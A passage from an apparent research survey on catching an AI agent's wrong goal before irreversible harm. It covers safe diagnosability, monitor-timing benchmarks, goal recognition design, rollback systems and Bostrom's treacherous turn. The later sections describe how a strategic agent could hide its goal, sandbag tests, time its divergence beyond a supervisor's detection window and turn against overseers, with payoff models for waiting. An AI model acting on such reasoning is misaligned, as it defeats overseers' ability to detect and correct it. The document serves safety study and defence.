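### Several irreversible steps, and options that close gradually

A task with several irreversible steps needs a separate check for each. Suppose they fall at steps 394, 400 and 420, with *d* = 390, *m* = 6 and *r* = 5 as before. The agent halts after step 401, so the alarm prevents only step 420. Holding all three steps for review would also prevent step 400, but not step 394, because by then the reviewer would have seen only five of the seven steps of evidence that the alarm requires.

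Late pruning in the migration also involves two irreversible steps, because nobody can undo the pruning once the old store is gone. Only the agent with the wrong goal proposes pruning at step 39, so a gate that is still running could hold it. This would require the company to keep the gate running after the danger appears to be over, and the harm to depend on another action that passes through the gate. If step 38 had given the agent the only administrator password, the agent could switch the gate off before pruning anything. If step 38 had sent the records to an outside firm, they could leak without further action from the agent.

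Sometimes the last option closes gradually rather than through a single action. Suppose the company's applications switch to the new store at step 380, and about 50 new orders arrive during each later step. Going back to the old store means re-entering those orders by hand, and the staff can manage 500. They would have about 500 to re-enter after step 390 and 550 after step 391. If going back is the only remedy, *h* is 391, nine steps before any deletion. If the agent diverges at step 390, there is no time to gather even one more step of evidence.

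Pre-execution review is weaker here because customers keep ordering while the agent is paused, so going back takes more work the longer the reviewer deliberates. The 500th order is also an arbitrary limit, so a quicker response saves work even when it comes after *h*. This loss of options differs from a measured point of no return, after which an agent's estimated chance of success stays near zero even if every step so far is reversible.

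### Detecting a hidden fault before it does damage

Control engineers faced the same problem in machines, where sensors were few and faults such as a stuck valve were hard to observe directly. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of diagnosability to work in the early 1990s on vehicles at Ford and on heating and ventilation systems with Johnson Controls. The engineers modelled each machine as a discrete event system, which moves between states through events such as opening a valve. A fault is an event *f* that the sensors don't register, so an observer has to infer it from the events they do register.

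A fault is diagnosable if an observer can always detect it with certainty within a bounded number of events. Let *L* be the set of event sequences that the system can produce. Then *f* is diagnosable if

(∃*n*)(∀*s* ending in *f*)(∀*t* that can follow *s*): |*t*| ≥ *n* ⇒ *D*(*st*),

where *D*(*st*) means that every sequence in *L* with the same observations as *st* also contains *f*. The condition fails if a faulty run can continue for arbitrarily long while producing the same observations as some run without the fault.

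For an agent, acquiring the wrong goal can be treated as a hidden event at the start of the task. Diagnosability then guarantees that the goal will eventually be identifiable from the log, but this may happen too late, because *n* can be larger than the number of steps before the damage.

Paoli and Lafortune added that requirement in *Safe diagnosability of discrete event systems* (2003). Let Φ be the set of event sequences that are forbidden once the fault has occurred. A system is safe diagnosable if *f* is diagnosable with some bound *n* and, for every *s* ending in *f* and every continuation *t* of length *n*,

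the run *s* *t*<sub>c</sub> contains no forbidden sequence after *f*,

where *t*<sub>c</sub> is the shortest initial part of *t* after which the observer is certain. Because Φ applies only after the fault, the same event can be permitted under the intended goal and forbidden under the wrong one.

A small automaton illustrates the condition. In this version of the migration, "delete" removes only the old store, "wipe" also removes the backups, and "serve" stands for ordinary operation, which continues indefinitely. The log records every event except *f*, and Φ contains only "wipe".

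```
Intended goal:  0 --copy--> 1 --test--> 2 --delete--> 3 --serve--> 3
Wrong goal:     0 --f--> 4 --copy--> 5 --test--> 6 --wipe--> 7 --serve--> 7
```

After "copy" and "test", the system could be in state 2 or state 6. "Wipe" leaves only state 7, so the observer becomes certain of the fault three events after *f*, and the fault is diagnosable with *n* = 3. But *t*<sub>c</sub> is "copy, test, wipe", which contains the forbidden event, so the system is not safe diagnosable. This is the case where *d* = *h*.

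Pre-execution review adds an event to the log. If the agent has to submit a request before each deletion, "ask to wipe" reveals the wrong goal before "wipe" happens, and the system becomes safe diagnosable. If the agent instead skips tables early, the wrong-goal run is *f*, "skip", "test", "delete", and "delete" is now forbidden. The observer is certain of the wrong goal after "skip", so the system is safe diagnosable even without review.

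In late pruning, the wrong-goal run is *f*, "copy", "test", "delete", "prune". Whether the system passes depends on what the company forbids. If an agent with the wrong goal must never delete the old store, the system fails with or without review, because an agent with the right goal submits the same request to delete. If the company forbids only "delete" followed by "prune", a request to prune reveals the wrong goal in time. If the log records both "prune" and "serve" as "maintenance", the fault isn't even diagnosable.

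*Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* (Qiu and Kumar, 2005) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to apply. The system must be diagnosable in the ordinary sense, and the observer must also recognise the fault without delay on every boundary safe trace, which is a run that is still safe but could become unsafe with one more event. The theorem covers several observers who see different events and don't communicate, and a single observer is the simplest case.

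In their example, a healthy system produces one *a* followed by any number of *b*s, while a faulty one produces two *a*s before the *b*s. If the second *a* is already unsafe, someone has to detect the fault after the first *a*, when the two systems look identical. If the danger begins one event later, the second *a* reveals the fault in time, even though the machine and sensors are the same.

### A way to stop after detection

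Detecting a fault in time helps only if someone can still act on it. In *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008) call a system safe controllable if it is safe diagnosable and, after detection, every continuation that leads to a forbidden sequence contains an event that the supervisor can block first. In their example, the supervisor blocks the forbidden event itself, so in practice it only needs to still be able to prevent the sequence.

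In the example, a controller orders a valve to open and then starts a pump that moves fluid through it. If the valve has stuck shut, starting the pump is unsafe and therefore forbidden. Pressure in the pipe stays high after the order to open the valve, which reveals the fault before the pump starts. The controller can then block the start, and can also hand over to a second controller that opens a spare valve so the work continues.

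The migration could be safe diagnosable without being safe controllable. Suppose that at step 30 the agent books the deletion of the old store and its backups with the hosting provider, to take effect at step 38, and the provider doesn't allow cancellations. The booking reveals the agent's goal, but blocking the agent's later commands can't stop the deletion. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) defines an indicator state as one from which a fault is certain to occur within a finite number of steps. The booking puts the migration in such a state, so for the timing condition, the irreversible step is the booking at step 30.

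Stopping the agent can also cause harm. If someone halts it when half the applications write to the old store and half to the new one, the records in the two stores will diverge. Paoli and colleagues treat safe operation after a fault as a further property, called active fault tolerance. It requires a replacement controller that can meet the original specification or a reduced one. The migration would need an equivalent, such as a tested way to return every application to the old store.

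Engineers check these properties on a model before the system runs. According to *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), a system that isn't diagnosable must be modified before deployment. *Safe Diagnosability of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Liu and Qiu, 2008) extends safe diagnosability to systems with random behaviour, and *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations* (2026) allows for observations that arrive late. An agent needs both extensions because its choices are partly random and its logs may lag behind its actions.

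The assumption that the model includes every relevant faulty run is harder to satisfy. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails, but nobody can list everything a language-model agent with command-line access might do, or every wrong goal it might have. The theory is more useful for a narrow workflow with known tools, where it can show that a particular wrong goal would go undetected until it was too late. Passing the test, however, provides no evidence about goals the designer left out.

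### Labelling the steps in recorded trajectories

Researchers who train monitors for AI agents now label similar steps in recorded trajectories. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, mark three landmarks in each unsafe one:

- the signal, *s*, which is the first step at which the risk is observable from what has happened so far
- the boundary, *b*, which is the step whose execution violates the policy
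- the last preventable step, which is the latest one at which intervening still prevents the harm

They also write the last of these as *h*, and require *s* ≤ *b* ≤ *h*. Their last preventable step can be the irreversible step itself, because their monitor judges each action before it runs and can still block the harmful one. A monitor that sees only completed actions would have to intervene at least one step earlier.

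A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, places the landmarks after reading the complete trajectory. It may place them only on the agent's own actions, so a malicious request from a user doesn't count as a signal. If no earlier action gives a warning, the signal and the boundary are the same step. An attempted irreversible operation counts even if it fails. A second model then accepts, revises or rejects each label, using only the part of the trajectory visible at that step and without access to the first model's reasoning.

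Gu and colleagues caution that the signal is subjective, because it depends on when someone judges the evidence to be sufficient. They therefore measure a monitor's timing relative to the last preventable step, which is fixed by the irreversible action. This is sensible, although deciding which action is irreversible also takes judgement. The signal is also not quite the same as the divergence step, because a labeller who knows the outcome may see a warning in a step that an agent with the intended goal would also have taken.

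Gu and colleagues check the harm labels by comparing how many unsafe trajectories each monitor flags at any point with how many it flags in time. For 12 of 14 monitors, the gap is at most 2.3 percentage points. If the labels came too early, many correct interventions would count as late and the gap would be larger. The comparison can't detect labels that come too late, because late interventions would then count as timely and the gap would narrow.

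The data also includes 512 pairs, each made up of an unsafe trajectory and a harmless twin with identical records until the boundary. At the boundary, the two differ in a permission, a recipient, the origin of some information or the agent's action. An alarm on any shared step would also stop the harmless twin, so the divergence step in these pairs is the boundary by design.

The required order of the landmarks cannot represent the late-pruning case. Deleting the old store at step 38 violates no policy, so all three landmarks would fall on the pruning at step 39. No landmark would mark step 38, when the company lost its last other copy. Data labelled this way cannot show how often agents remove the means of correction before their goals become visible.

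*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,139 synthetic trajectories that uses two landmarks. The earliest-signal turn is where the first sign of risk appears, and the trigger turn is where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. An intervention counts as timely only if it comes strictly before the trigger turn, so blocking the harmful action at the last moment does not count. Two models placed the landmarks and assigned risk categories, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.756, and human reviewers agreed with the results 90.4% of the time.

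The best of the 16 models tested, GPT-4o, interrupted inside the window and identified the right type of risk in 40.74% of trajectories. On average, the models interrupted too early in 46.61% of cases and too late in only 0.44%. Sun and colleagues instructed the model that generated the trajectories to include a warning before every trigger, so the benchmark leaves out cases in which no warning comes in time. The low rate of late interruptions is therefore weak evidence that late detection is a minor problem.

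## Can a task be redesigned so that the goal shows before the irreversible step?

Sometimes it can. The company in the migration example can change the task so that an agent with the wrong goal has to act differently sooner, or it can postpone or remove the irreversible step. Researchers in automated planning have an exact method for the first, though they have tried it mostly in small artificial worlds. Postponing irreversible steps is ordinary engineering practice, and several recent systems for AI agents automate parts of it.

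### Measuring how long a goal can stay hidden

Goal recognition means working out an agent's goal from its actions. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) study how to change the environment, rather than the observer, so that any agent in it reveals its goal as early as possible. In their example, airport officials want to know whether a passenger is heading for domestic or international flights. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before turning towards one of the gates. A single barrier in front of the entrance makes every passenger turn immediately, and nobody has to walk any further than before.

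They call a path non-distinctive if it begins an optimal plan for each of at least two goals. Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the length of the longest non-distinctive path, which is 4 in the airport without the barrier and 0 with it. The definition assumes that agents always choose an optimal plan, that every action has a predictable result, and that the observer sees every action.

A small grid is enough to work through the calculation. An agent starts at S and moves one square at a time to either A or B.

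```
A  .  B
.  .  .
.  S  .
```

Each goal is three steps away. With U, L and R for up, left and right, the shortest routes are as follows.

| Layout | Shortest routes to A | Shortest routes to B | wcd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | LUU, ULU, UUL | RUU, URU, UUR | 2 |
| No step up from the centre square | LUU, ULU | RUU, URU | 1 |
| No step up from S | LUU | RUU | 0 |

In the open grid, an agent heading for either corner can begin with two steps up, but its third step reveals the goal. Removing the step up from the centre leaves one ambiguous step, and removing the step up from S leaves none. Both corners are still three steps away after either change. Keren and colleagues require that a redesign not increase the minimum plan cost for any goal. Among the changes that lower wcd the most, they prefer the one that removes the fewest actions.

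### Calculating wcd with a planner

Listing every route quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, so Keren and colleagues translate the question into a classical planning problem, which an existing planner can solve. A planner is a program that searches for the optimal sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal.

The translated problem contains two copies of the agent, one for each goal. They start in the same state and follow these rules:

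- While the copies act together, each joint step costs 2 − ε, slightly less than two separate steps.
- They can split at any point, at no cost, but cannot rejoin.
- After the split, each copy pays 1 for every step it takes towards its own goal.

With ε = 0.1 in the open grid, splitting immediately costs 6 in total, splitting after one joint step costs 5.9, and splitting after two costs 5.8. The lowest-cost solution therefore keeps the copies together for as long as possible, and its number of joint steps is the wcd. The discount must be too small to make a detour worthwhile, which is guaranteed if ε is less than 1 divided by the second-highest goal cost (here, 1/3). For more than two goals, the planner repeats the calculation for every pair, and the largest result is the wcd.

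To lower wcd, a second search tries removing sets of actions. It only needs to consider actions in the two plans that currently share the longest opening, because removing any other action leaves both plans intact. It also abandons any set of removals that eliminates every optimal plan for a goal.

Keren and colleagues tested this on 710 problems from four standard planning domains. Calculating wcd took an average of 0.4 to 27.5 seconds, depending on the domain, compared with 7.4 to 59.6 seconds for a direct search through paths. Within a 30-minute limit, the search for removals lowered wcd in fewer than half of the problems in every domain: 47% in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in logistics and 9% in block stacking. The average reductions ranged from 1 to about 3.5 steps. In one grid problem, removing just one move lowered wcd from 4 to 0.

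### Agents that take detours

Assuming that agents follow a shortest plan is convenient but unrealistic. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2015) gives each agent a budget of extra steps and treats every plan within that budget as possible. The paper proves that increasing the budget never lowers wcd, because every plan that was possible before remains possible. In the small grid, increasing the budget raises wcd a lot.

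| Extra steps allowed | wcd in the open grid | wcd with no step up from S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |

With two extra steps, an agent that cannot go straight up from S can go left, up, right and up. After those four steps it is halfway between the corners and can still reach either in one more step, so removing the step up from S no longer helps.

The airport behaves the same way. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) reports that allowing two extra steps raises the airport's wcd from 4 to 6, that the single barrier makes no difference, and that three barriers bring it down to 0. Three barriers can only do this if they also stop people from turning back, because someone who steps left and returns to the entrance has used two steps and could still be going to either gate.

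Redesign can still help when agents have a budget of extra steps. In Keren and colleagues' 2015 experiments, most agents had four extra steps, and the search could remove up to four actions. Depending on the domain, redesign lowered wcd in 35% to 87% of problems, by an average of 1.3 to 4.5 steps. These figures can't be compared with those from 2014 because some of the problems were different and the time limit was longer.

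AI agents would need a generous budget for detours. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models on the same 82 engineering tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 recorded events per task and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 337.2. Failed attempts explain some of the difference, but variation this large makes it unsafe to assume that an agent takes close to the shortest route. The budget could also cover an agent that deliberately takes detours to hide its goal.

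### Actions the observer cannot see

Missing observations can hide a goal even when the agent takes the shortest route. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) illustrates this with a truck and three parcels. One goal is to take parcel 1 to the second location and parcels 2 and 3 to the third. The other is to take parcel 1 to the third location and parcel 3 to the first. An observer who sees every action knows the goal after two of them, because loading parcel 1 is the only step that fits both goals.

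If a roof over the depot hides all loading and unloading, the observer sees only the truck, which drives from the first location to the second and then the third under either goal. The wcd rises from 1 to 8. Those eight steps are the entire plan for the first goal, so the agent can finish it before the observer can tell which goal it was pursuing. A sensor on parcel 2 brings the wcd back to 1.

A log with too little detail can cause the same problem for an AI agent's supervisor. If the migration log records only "copy job finished", any tables the agent skips at step 12 are as hidden as the parcels.

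On the benchmark problems, hiding actions at random had a milder effect. With 20% of actions hidden, average wcd rose from 3.45 to 3.84 in one grid domain and from 2.06 to 2.82 in block stacking. The truck example suggests that which actions are hidden matters more than how many. In the same grid domain, four changes to the environment lowered the average from 3.84 to 3.35 when they only added sensors, to 2.92 when they only removed actions, and to 2.6 when the search could combine the two. For an AI agent, combining them would mean improving its logs and removing some of its permissions.

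### Learning how agents actually behave

A budget allows every detour of a given length, including ones that no agent would take. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead use a model of how a particular kind of agent behaves. They train a neural network to predict wcd from the layout, then change the layout step by step, each time in the way predicted to lower wcd most. On a 6-by-6 grid, this took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for an exhaustive search. On a 13-by-13 grid, the exact methods could not finish a single layout within an hour.

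To model how people move, the researchers recorded 200 online workers moving through small grids. A neural network trained on these recordings correctly predicted 84% of the moves of workers it had not seen, compared with 71% when assuming that people take the shortest route. In a second experiment, another 200 workers moved through 30 layouts in their original or redesigned form. In layouts designed using the model of human behaviour, people with different goals shared the fewest actions, and an inference program identified their goals more accurately from part of their route.

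This is good evidence that redesign works on real decision-makers, but the budget allowed up to 20 changes to a grid of 36 squares, and few companies could alter a workflow that freely. Kasumba and colleagues also assume that people's habits stay the same and that the observer sees everything.

Their measure also offers a weaker guarantee. It counts the opening actions shared by the paths that the model predicts for each goal, whereas the original definition covers every optimal plan. If an agent departs from its predicted path, its goal may stay ambiguous for longer than the "worst case".

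A company could try something similar with a language-model agent by running it on copies of the migration. In half of the runs, it would tell the agent to keep every record, and in the other half, to minimise the bill. It would then compare the logs to see when they start to differ. An agent told to minimise the bill may not behave like one that misread its instructions, so the result would be only a rough estimate of *d*.

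### Why a lower wcd may not help

An agent that behaves as the model assumes reveals its goal by step wcd + 1, unless it has already finished. This helps only if that step leaves enough time to stop the agent before the irreversible step *h*.

Suppose that entering the centre square of the small grid is irreversible. In the open grid, an agent can enter it at step 1 whichever goal it has. Removing the upward move from the centre lowers wcd from 2 to 1, but the agent can still enter the centre at step 1 with its goal unknown. Removing the upward move from S helps, because no shortest route then passes through the centre.

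The migration has the same problem. In the late-pruning version, the agent deletes the old store at step 38 and starts pruning the new one at step 39, so wcd is 38. If the company cuts eight redundant tests, wcd falls to 30. But the deletion also moves to step 30, so the agent still reveals its goal one step after the deletion.

A change can also raise wcd while removing the danger. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to delete from the new store just before step 38, an agent seeking the lowest bill won't prune earlier, because step 38 requires matching copies, and can't prune later. Both goals now lead to the same 40 steps, so wcd rises from 38 to 40, but the closed accounts survive. But the company has learned nothing about the agent's goal, which matters if it later gives the agent a job with wider permissions.

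Another difficulty is that wcd takes the maximum over every pair of goals, so two harmless goals that look alike for a long time can keep it high even after a redesign has separated the pair that matters. For safety, it is more useful to know whether any ambiguous path contains an irreversible action. The two-copy method could probably be adapted to check this by requiring the copies to take such an action together before they split. Keren and colleagues were interested in early recognition for its own sake and do not attempt this.

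### Moving the irreversible step

The other approach changes when the damage becomes permanent, without changing the agent's behaviour. For late pruning, the company has at least three ways to do this.

| Change to the plan | When the wrong goal shows | When the last other copy disappears | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old store for 30 days | Step 39 | Day 30 | A month of paying for both stores |
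| Hold all deletions for one final release | Step 39, as a proposal | After step 40 | Later steps cannot depend on the deletion |
| Delete and tidy up in 50 batches | During the first batch | One batch at a time | Slower work, and possible loss of the first batch |

Keeping the old store is the simplest option. Someone has to compare the two stores before the delay ends on day 30, and the delay must apply to every route the agent can use, including the kind of API that bypassed a similar delay in the PocketOS incident. The delay also has no effect on pruning that starts after it ends, for example during a cost review on day 31.

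With batches, the agent deletes 2% of the old tables, tidies up their copies in the new store, and waits for a check before continuing. If it prunes closed accounts in the first batch, the company loses those records but keeps the other 98% of the tables. This only works if the agent has to finish tidying each batch before it starts the next, because otherwise it could delete all the old tables before anyone sees how it tidies.

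Reordering the work takes even less effort, but it may not be enough. The company could ask the agent to tidy the new store before deleting the old one. An agent seeking the lowest bill would still have a reason to delay pruning, since pruning early would block the deletion that saves the most money. The company would also have to withdraw the agent's permission to prune once the tidying stage ends.

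### Holding effects until a final release

Several systems automate the second option in the table by borrowing from database transactions, in which a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. Under *Cordon* (2026), an agent can change local files immediately if the system can restore them. The system releases effects on the outside world only after checking the whole transaction against what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do, and the applicable policy. In *MMLA* (2026), a proposed design for systems that update themselves while working, the system makes proposals in a sandbox and an independent executor decides which ones take effect.

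This would make late pruning visible in time, because a reviewer would see the proposed deletion and pruning together before either took effect.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) hold back irreversible effects until the transaction is final. They report that, in their tests, this prevented such effects from occurring too early. The result covers only actions that someone had correctly classified as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi's conflicting tool ratings show that correct classification can't be assumed.

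The final release becomes the new irreversible step. For example, *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, saves a copy of a database's structure and rows before an agent drops it, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. It erases that copy when the agent's session is committed, since no undo is possible after that point. Pruning in a later session would therefore be as damaging as before.

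Some tasks can't be done if every message is held for a single release. An agent negotiating a price by email can't continue until the supplier replies, and the supplier won't reply to a message still in a queue. The company would have to release each message separately, with less of the agent's later behaviour to judge it by.

### What rollback can and cannot undo

An agent does not need to wait until its goal is clear before taking actions that can be reversed. Rollback systems save the agent's environment at intervals and restore it on request. Zhuang and colleagues' system saves the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision, and the agent can return to an earlier point with a summary of what it tried. They compared strategies on two models, and with both, this one completed more tasks than continuing from the current state, restarting with notes, or having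 a safety model review each action.

Restoring files alone can leave the system in an inconsistent state. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that a program may still hold the contents of files that no longer exist, so it saves files and running processes together. Remote services are harder to restore because the agent's operator usually cannot take a snapshot of them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records a compensating action for each supported change. For a database, it keeps the original values of the rows that the agent alters so that it can put them back. This added 1% to 3% to the time that system and database administration tasks took. SagaLLM, as *POLAR* describes it, prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails.

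Rollback improves performance, particularly when the agent remembers why it went back. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. Agents using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.75% of tasks with both rollback and a memory of earlier attempts, 70.48% with the memory alone and 69.37% with rollback alone. They rolled back less than once per task on average. A simulation can be reset completely, so the experiment didn't test actions with lasting effects outside it.

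None of these systems can recall a message that someone has read. Zhuang and colleagues state that their system cannot undo network requests or calls to external services, and *CoAgent* treats external mail and payments as irreversible. A refund may compensate for a mistaken payment if the recipient cooperates. Disclosure is harder to remedy. Zhai and colleagues note that an operator can always remove information from an agent's context by truncating it, but there is no equivalent for a person or company that has received the data.

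Restoring an agent to an earlier point can repeat the harm, because the agent may word its requests slightly differently and the outside service will then treat them as new. *Always-On Agents* warns that this can send a payment twice or restore a permission that someone had revoked, unless the system records irreversible effects and replays the record instead of issuing the requests again. Zhuang and colleagues use such a record for the steps before the restore point. But an email sent after that point remains sent, and the agent may decide to send another.

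When the goal is ambiguous, it is also unclear who would ask for a rollback. In Zhuang and colleagues' system, the agent decides to roll back, usually because it is stuck, but an agent that is successfully lowering the bill isn't stuck. Yu and colleagues add a separate reviewer, which receives the task objective and signs of trouble such as repeated actions and steps with no effect. Pruning closed accounts would produce none of those signs, and the reviewer would have no reason to object if the instruction never mentioned the accounts. Planarian lets users request a rollback themselves, but they have to discover the problem while the saved state exists.

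### The price of a more revealing task

Removing an action also removes its legitimate uses. If the agent can no longer delete anything from the new store, someone else has to clear out failed copies. Keren and colleagues require that every goal remain as easy to reach as before, but this protects only the goals on their list.

Safety checks can also block useful work. In Zhuang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.4 did markedly worse when a safety model reviewed every proposed action and rejected those it classified as unsafe than it did without review. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about as well either way. The tasks tested engineering work, not protection against a wrong goal, so the comparison measures how review affected performance but not what review might have prevented.

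Holding actions back also takes time. Mohammadi and colleagues measured a delay of microseconds from the software around each tool call, not counting time spent waiting for approval or for other agents to finish. *CoAgent* refuses an irreversible call until every agent with priority has committed its work, so agents that could have worked in parallel may have to wait.

The hardest requirement of Keren and colleagues' method to meet is a complete list of the agent's possible goals, the actions it can take, and what each action will change. Such a list is realistic for an airport hall and perhaps for a migration with fixed steps, but not for an agent with a command line and internet access, which can create new actions by writing programs. Even a wcd of 0 means only that the agent's first step separates the listed goals. A passenger who has come to steal luggage could walk straight towards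 the domestic gate, and the officials would conclude that they were catching a domestic flight.

If a company gave the agent five specific commands instead of a command line, someone could check most of the possible plans and keep the irreversible commands separate. But the agent could then do only what those commands covered, which would rule out many of the unexpected repairs that made a general-purpose agent attractive.

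## What changes when the agent chooses to wait?

Keeping the old store for 30 days protects the company from an agent that prunes closed accounts as soon as it can. But an agent that understands why the company kept the old store could wait until day 31 to prune them. So far, the task and the goal have determined the divergence step *d*. A strategic agent chooses *d* itself, and it has a reason to put it at or after the irreversible step *h*.

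An agent does not always have to wait until the irreversible action to start acting on its own goal. In the 400-step migration, the supervisor needs six more steps of evidence and two steps to halt the agent, so step 391 is the latest point at which the agent can diverge and still be stopped in time. Holding step 400 for review moves that limit only to step 394. An agent that knew these numbers could diverge at step 395 and still carry out the deletion. An agent that had to guess how quickly the supervisor would act would have reason to wait longer, to leave a margin for error.

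### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this pattern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and does so increasingly well as its abilities grow. Once nobody can stop it, it begins without warning to pursue its own final goal. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, presents the argument as a reply to the obvious safety plan of testing an AI many times in a simulated environment and releasing it only if it always behaves well. Bostrom answers that an AI with the wrong goal would also behave well, in order to be released.

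The argument has six premises:

1. The AI has a final goal that conflicts with what its overseers want.
2. While it is weak, the overseers can shut it down or change its goal, and they will if they discover the conflict.
3. The AI knows this and can work out what behaviour would reassure them.
4. It cares enough about later outcomes to give something up for them now.
5. When the opportunity comes, the AI will still be running with the same goal.
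6. Its chance of succeeding against opposition will rise.

If all six premises hold, the AI does best to cooperate until opposition no longer matters. Bostrom defends the first premise separately, arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that AIs with very different goals would still share a reason to acquire resources.

An agent can cooperate early on without pretending. LessWrong's entry on the treacherous turn notes that a weak agent may cooperate because it gains more from trade than it would from force, and then stop trading when force becomes the better option. The entry also gives the reason in the second premise, that a weak agent wants to seem friendly so that its programmers leave it running and unmodified.

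Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might deliberately fail some of the harder tests to hide how capable it has become. It might even let its programmers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with a similar goal. It might also malfunction in a way that taught them a reassuring but false lesson.

In another of his examples, an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being useful and pleasant, because that works best. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too powerful to stop, it goes ahead without having waited or pretended. A supervisor looking for signs of deception before then would have found none, because the AI was not deceiving anyone. This version belongs with the innocent cases, even though the outcome is the same.

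### When waiting pays

A two-period model can show what the agent's choice to wait depends on. The agent can turn against its overseers in either period, and an attempt ends the game whether it succeeds or fails. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Success is worth 10 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and each period of cooperation is worth 1.

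Turning now is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the agent waits. If there is a 0.9 chance that the overseers will replace the agent before the second period, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so it turns now.

In general, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two chances of success, *V* the value of success, *c* the value of cooperating for a period, and *q* the chance that the agent is still in place with the same goal in the second period. If the agent would turn in the second period, it prefers to turn now when

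*p*₁*V* > *c* + *q* *p*₂*V*.

| Change to the model | Value of turning now | Value of not turning now | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | Waits, then turns |
| 90% chance of replacement | 2 | 1.9 | Turns now |
| Second period counts for a tenth as much | 2 | 1.9 | Turns now |
| Agent doesn't foresee a second period | 2 | 1 | Turns now |
| Chance of success stays at 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Waits, then turns |
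| Chance of success is 0.05 in both periods | 0.5 | 2 | Never turns |

The argument therefore depends on foresight, patience and a goal that lasts. It depends less strictly on rising chances. With a flat chance of 0.2, the agent still waits, because it can collect the reward for cooperating first and loses nothing by the delay. But it will turn now if the replacement risk is above 50%, whereas with rising chances the risk has to exceed 8/9, or about 89%. If cooperation were worth nothing to the agent, a flat chance would give it no reason to wait.

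Frequent replacement has mixed effects for the overseers. At a replacement risk of 88%, waiting is worth 2.08, so the agent waits, and it has about an 11% chance of both surviving and succeeding. At 90%, it turns now and succeeds 20% of the time. The higher risk makes the agent's success almost twice as likely, but it also lets the overseers see a failed attempt in the other 80% of cases. This is better for them if a success in the first period does limited damage and they learn a lot from a failure. If the agent cares only about the goal and expects its replacement to share it, as Bostrom imagined, the risk of replacement gives it no reason to turn sooner.

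With more periods, the agent may also turn before it is sure to win. Suppose cooperation is worth nothing, the chances of success over four periods are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the overseers replace the agent with probability 0.2 between periods. In the third period, turning is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, so the agent turns, and one attempt in five fails. The agent waits while its chances grow quickly enough to make up for the risk of being replaced, and turns when they no longer do.

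The model also assumes the agent knows the correct numbers, which a real agent would have to estimate. With a 50% risk of replacement, waiting is worth 5.5, so an agent that believes it already has a 60% chance of success turns now. If its true chance is 20%, it will probably fail.

### Would bad values show early?

In *Superintelligence*, a long review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out Bostrom's treacherous turn but sees no reason to expect it over other outcomes. He argues that people will build, teach and work with an AI rather than pick it at random from all possible minds, and that this should affect which goals it ends up with. This is a fair but incomplete reply to the first premise, because an agent can also learn a wrong goal from its teachers' mistakes, as the CoinRun agents did.

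Goertzel's review also gives reasons to doubt the fifth premise. An AI that keeps the same goal through every redesign has fewer designs to choose from, so he expects it to lose out to rivals without that constraint. He says that in OpenCog, his own AI project, the formal goals only guide the system, and other processes can lead it to redefine them. An agent whose goal is likely to change gains little by waiting, since whatever acts in the second period will probably have a different goal. In the model, this has the same effect as replacement. It makes a long deception less likely, but it gives an agent that foresees the change a reason to turn early or to protect its goal.

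His best-known objection, in a 2016 passage quoted on LessWrong, is that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to learn human values than to learn to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated. On this view, an AI with bad values will clumsily give itself away while it is still weak, which people sometimes call a "sordid stumble".

How convincing this is depends on how much the agent has to lie. An agent that answers searching questions about its plans every day for a year has to keep its answers consistent with one another and with what it does. The strategic migration agent has almost nothing to keep consistent, because it says nothing false unless someone asks what it plans to do with the closed accounts later. It also needs no special skill to work out what the company would approve of, because a good assistant has to know that anyway.

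LessWrong's entry adds that many tasks reward general capability, while relatively few reward having exactly the goals a human has. If so, training could produce an agent capable of pretending to have those goals before it produces one that actually has them. The objection also doesn't apply to the AI that wants its sponsor to be happy, because that AI fakes nothing until it has its new idea.

### If good behaviour proves nothing

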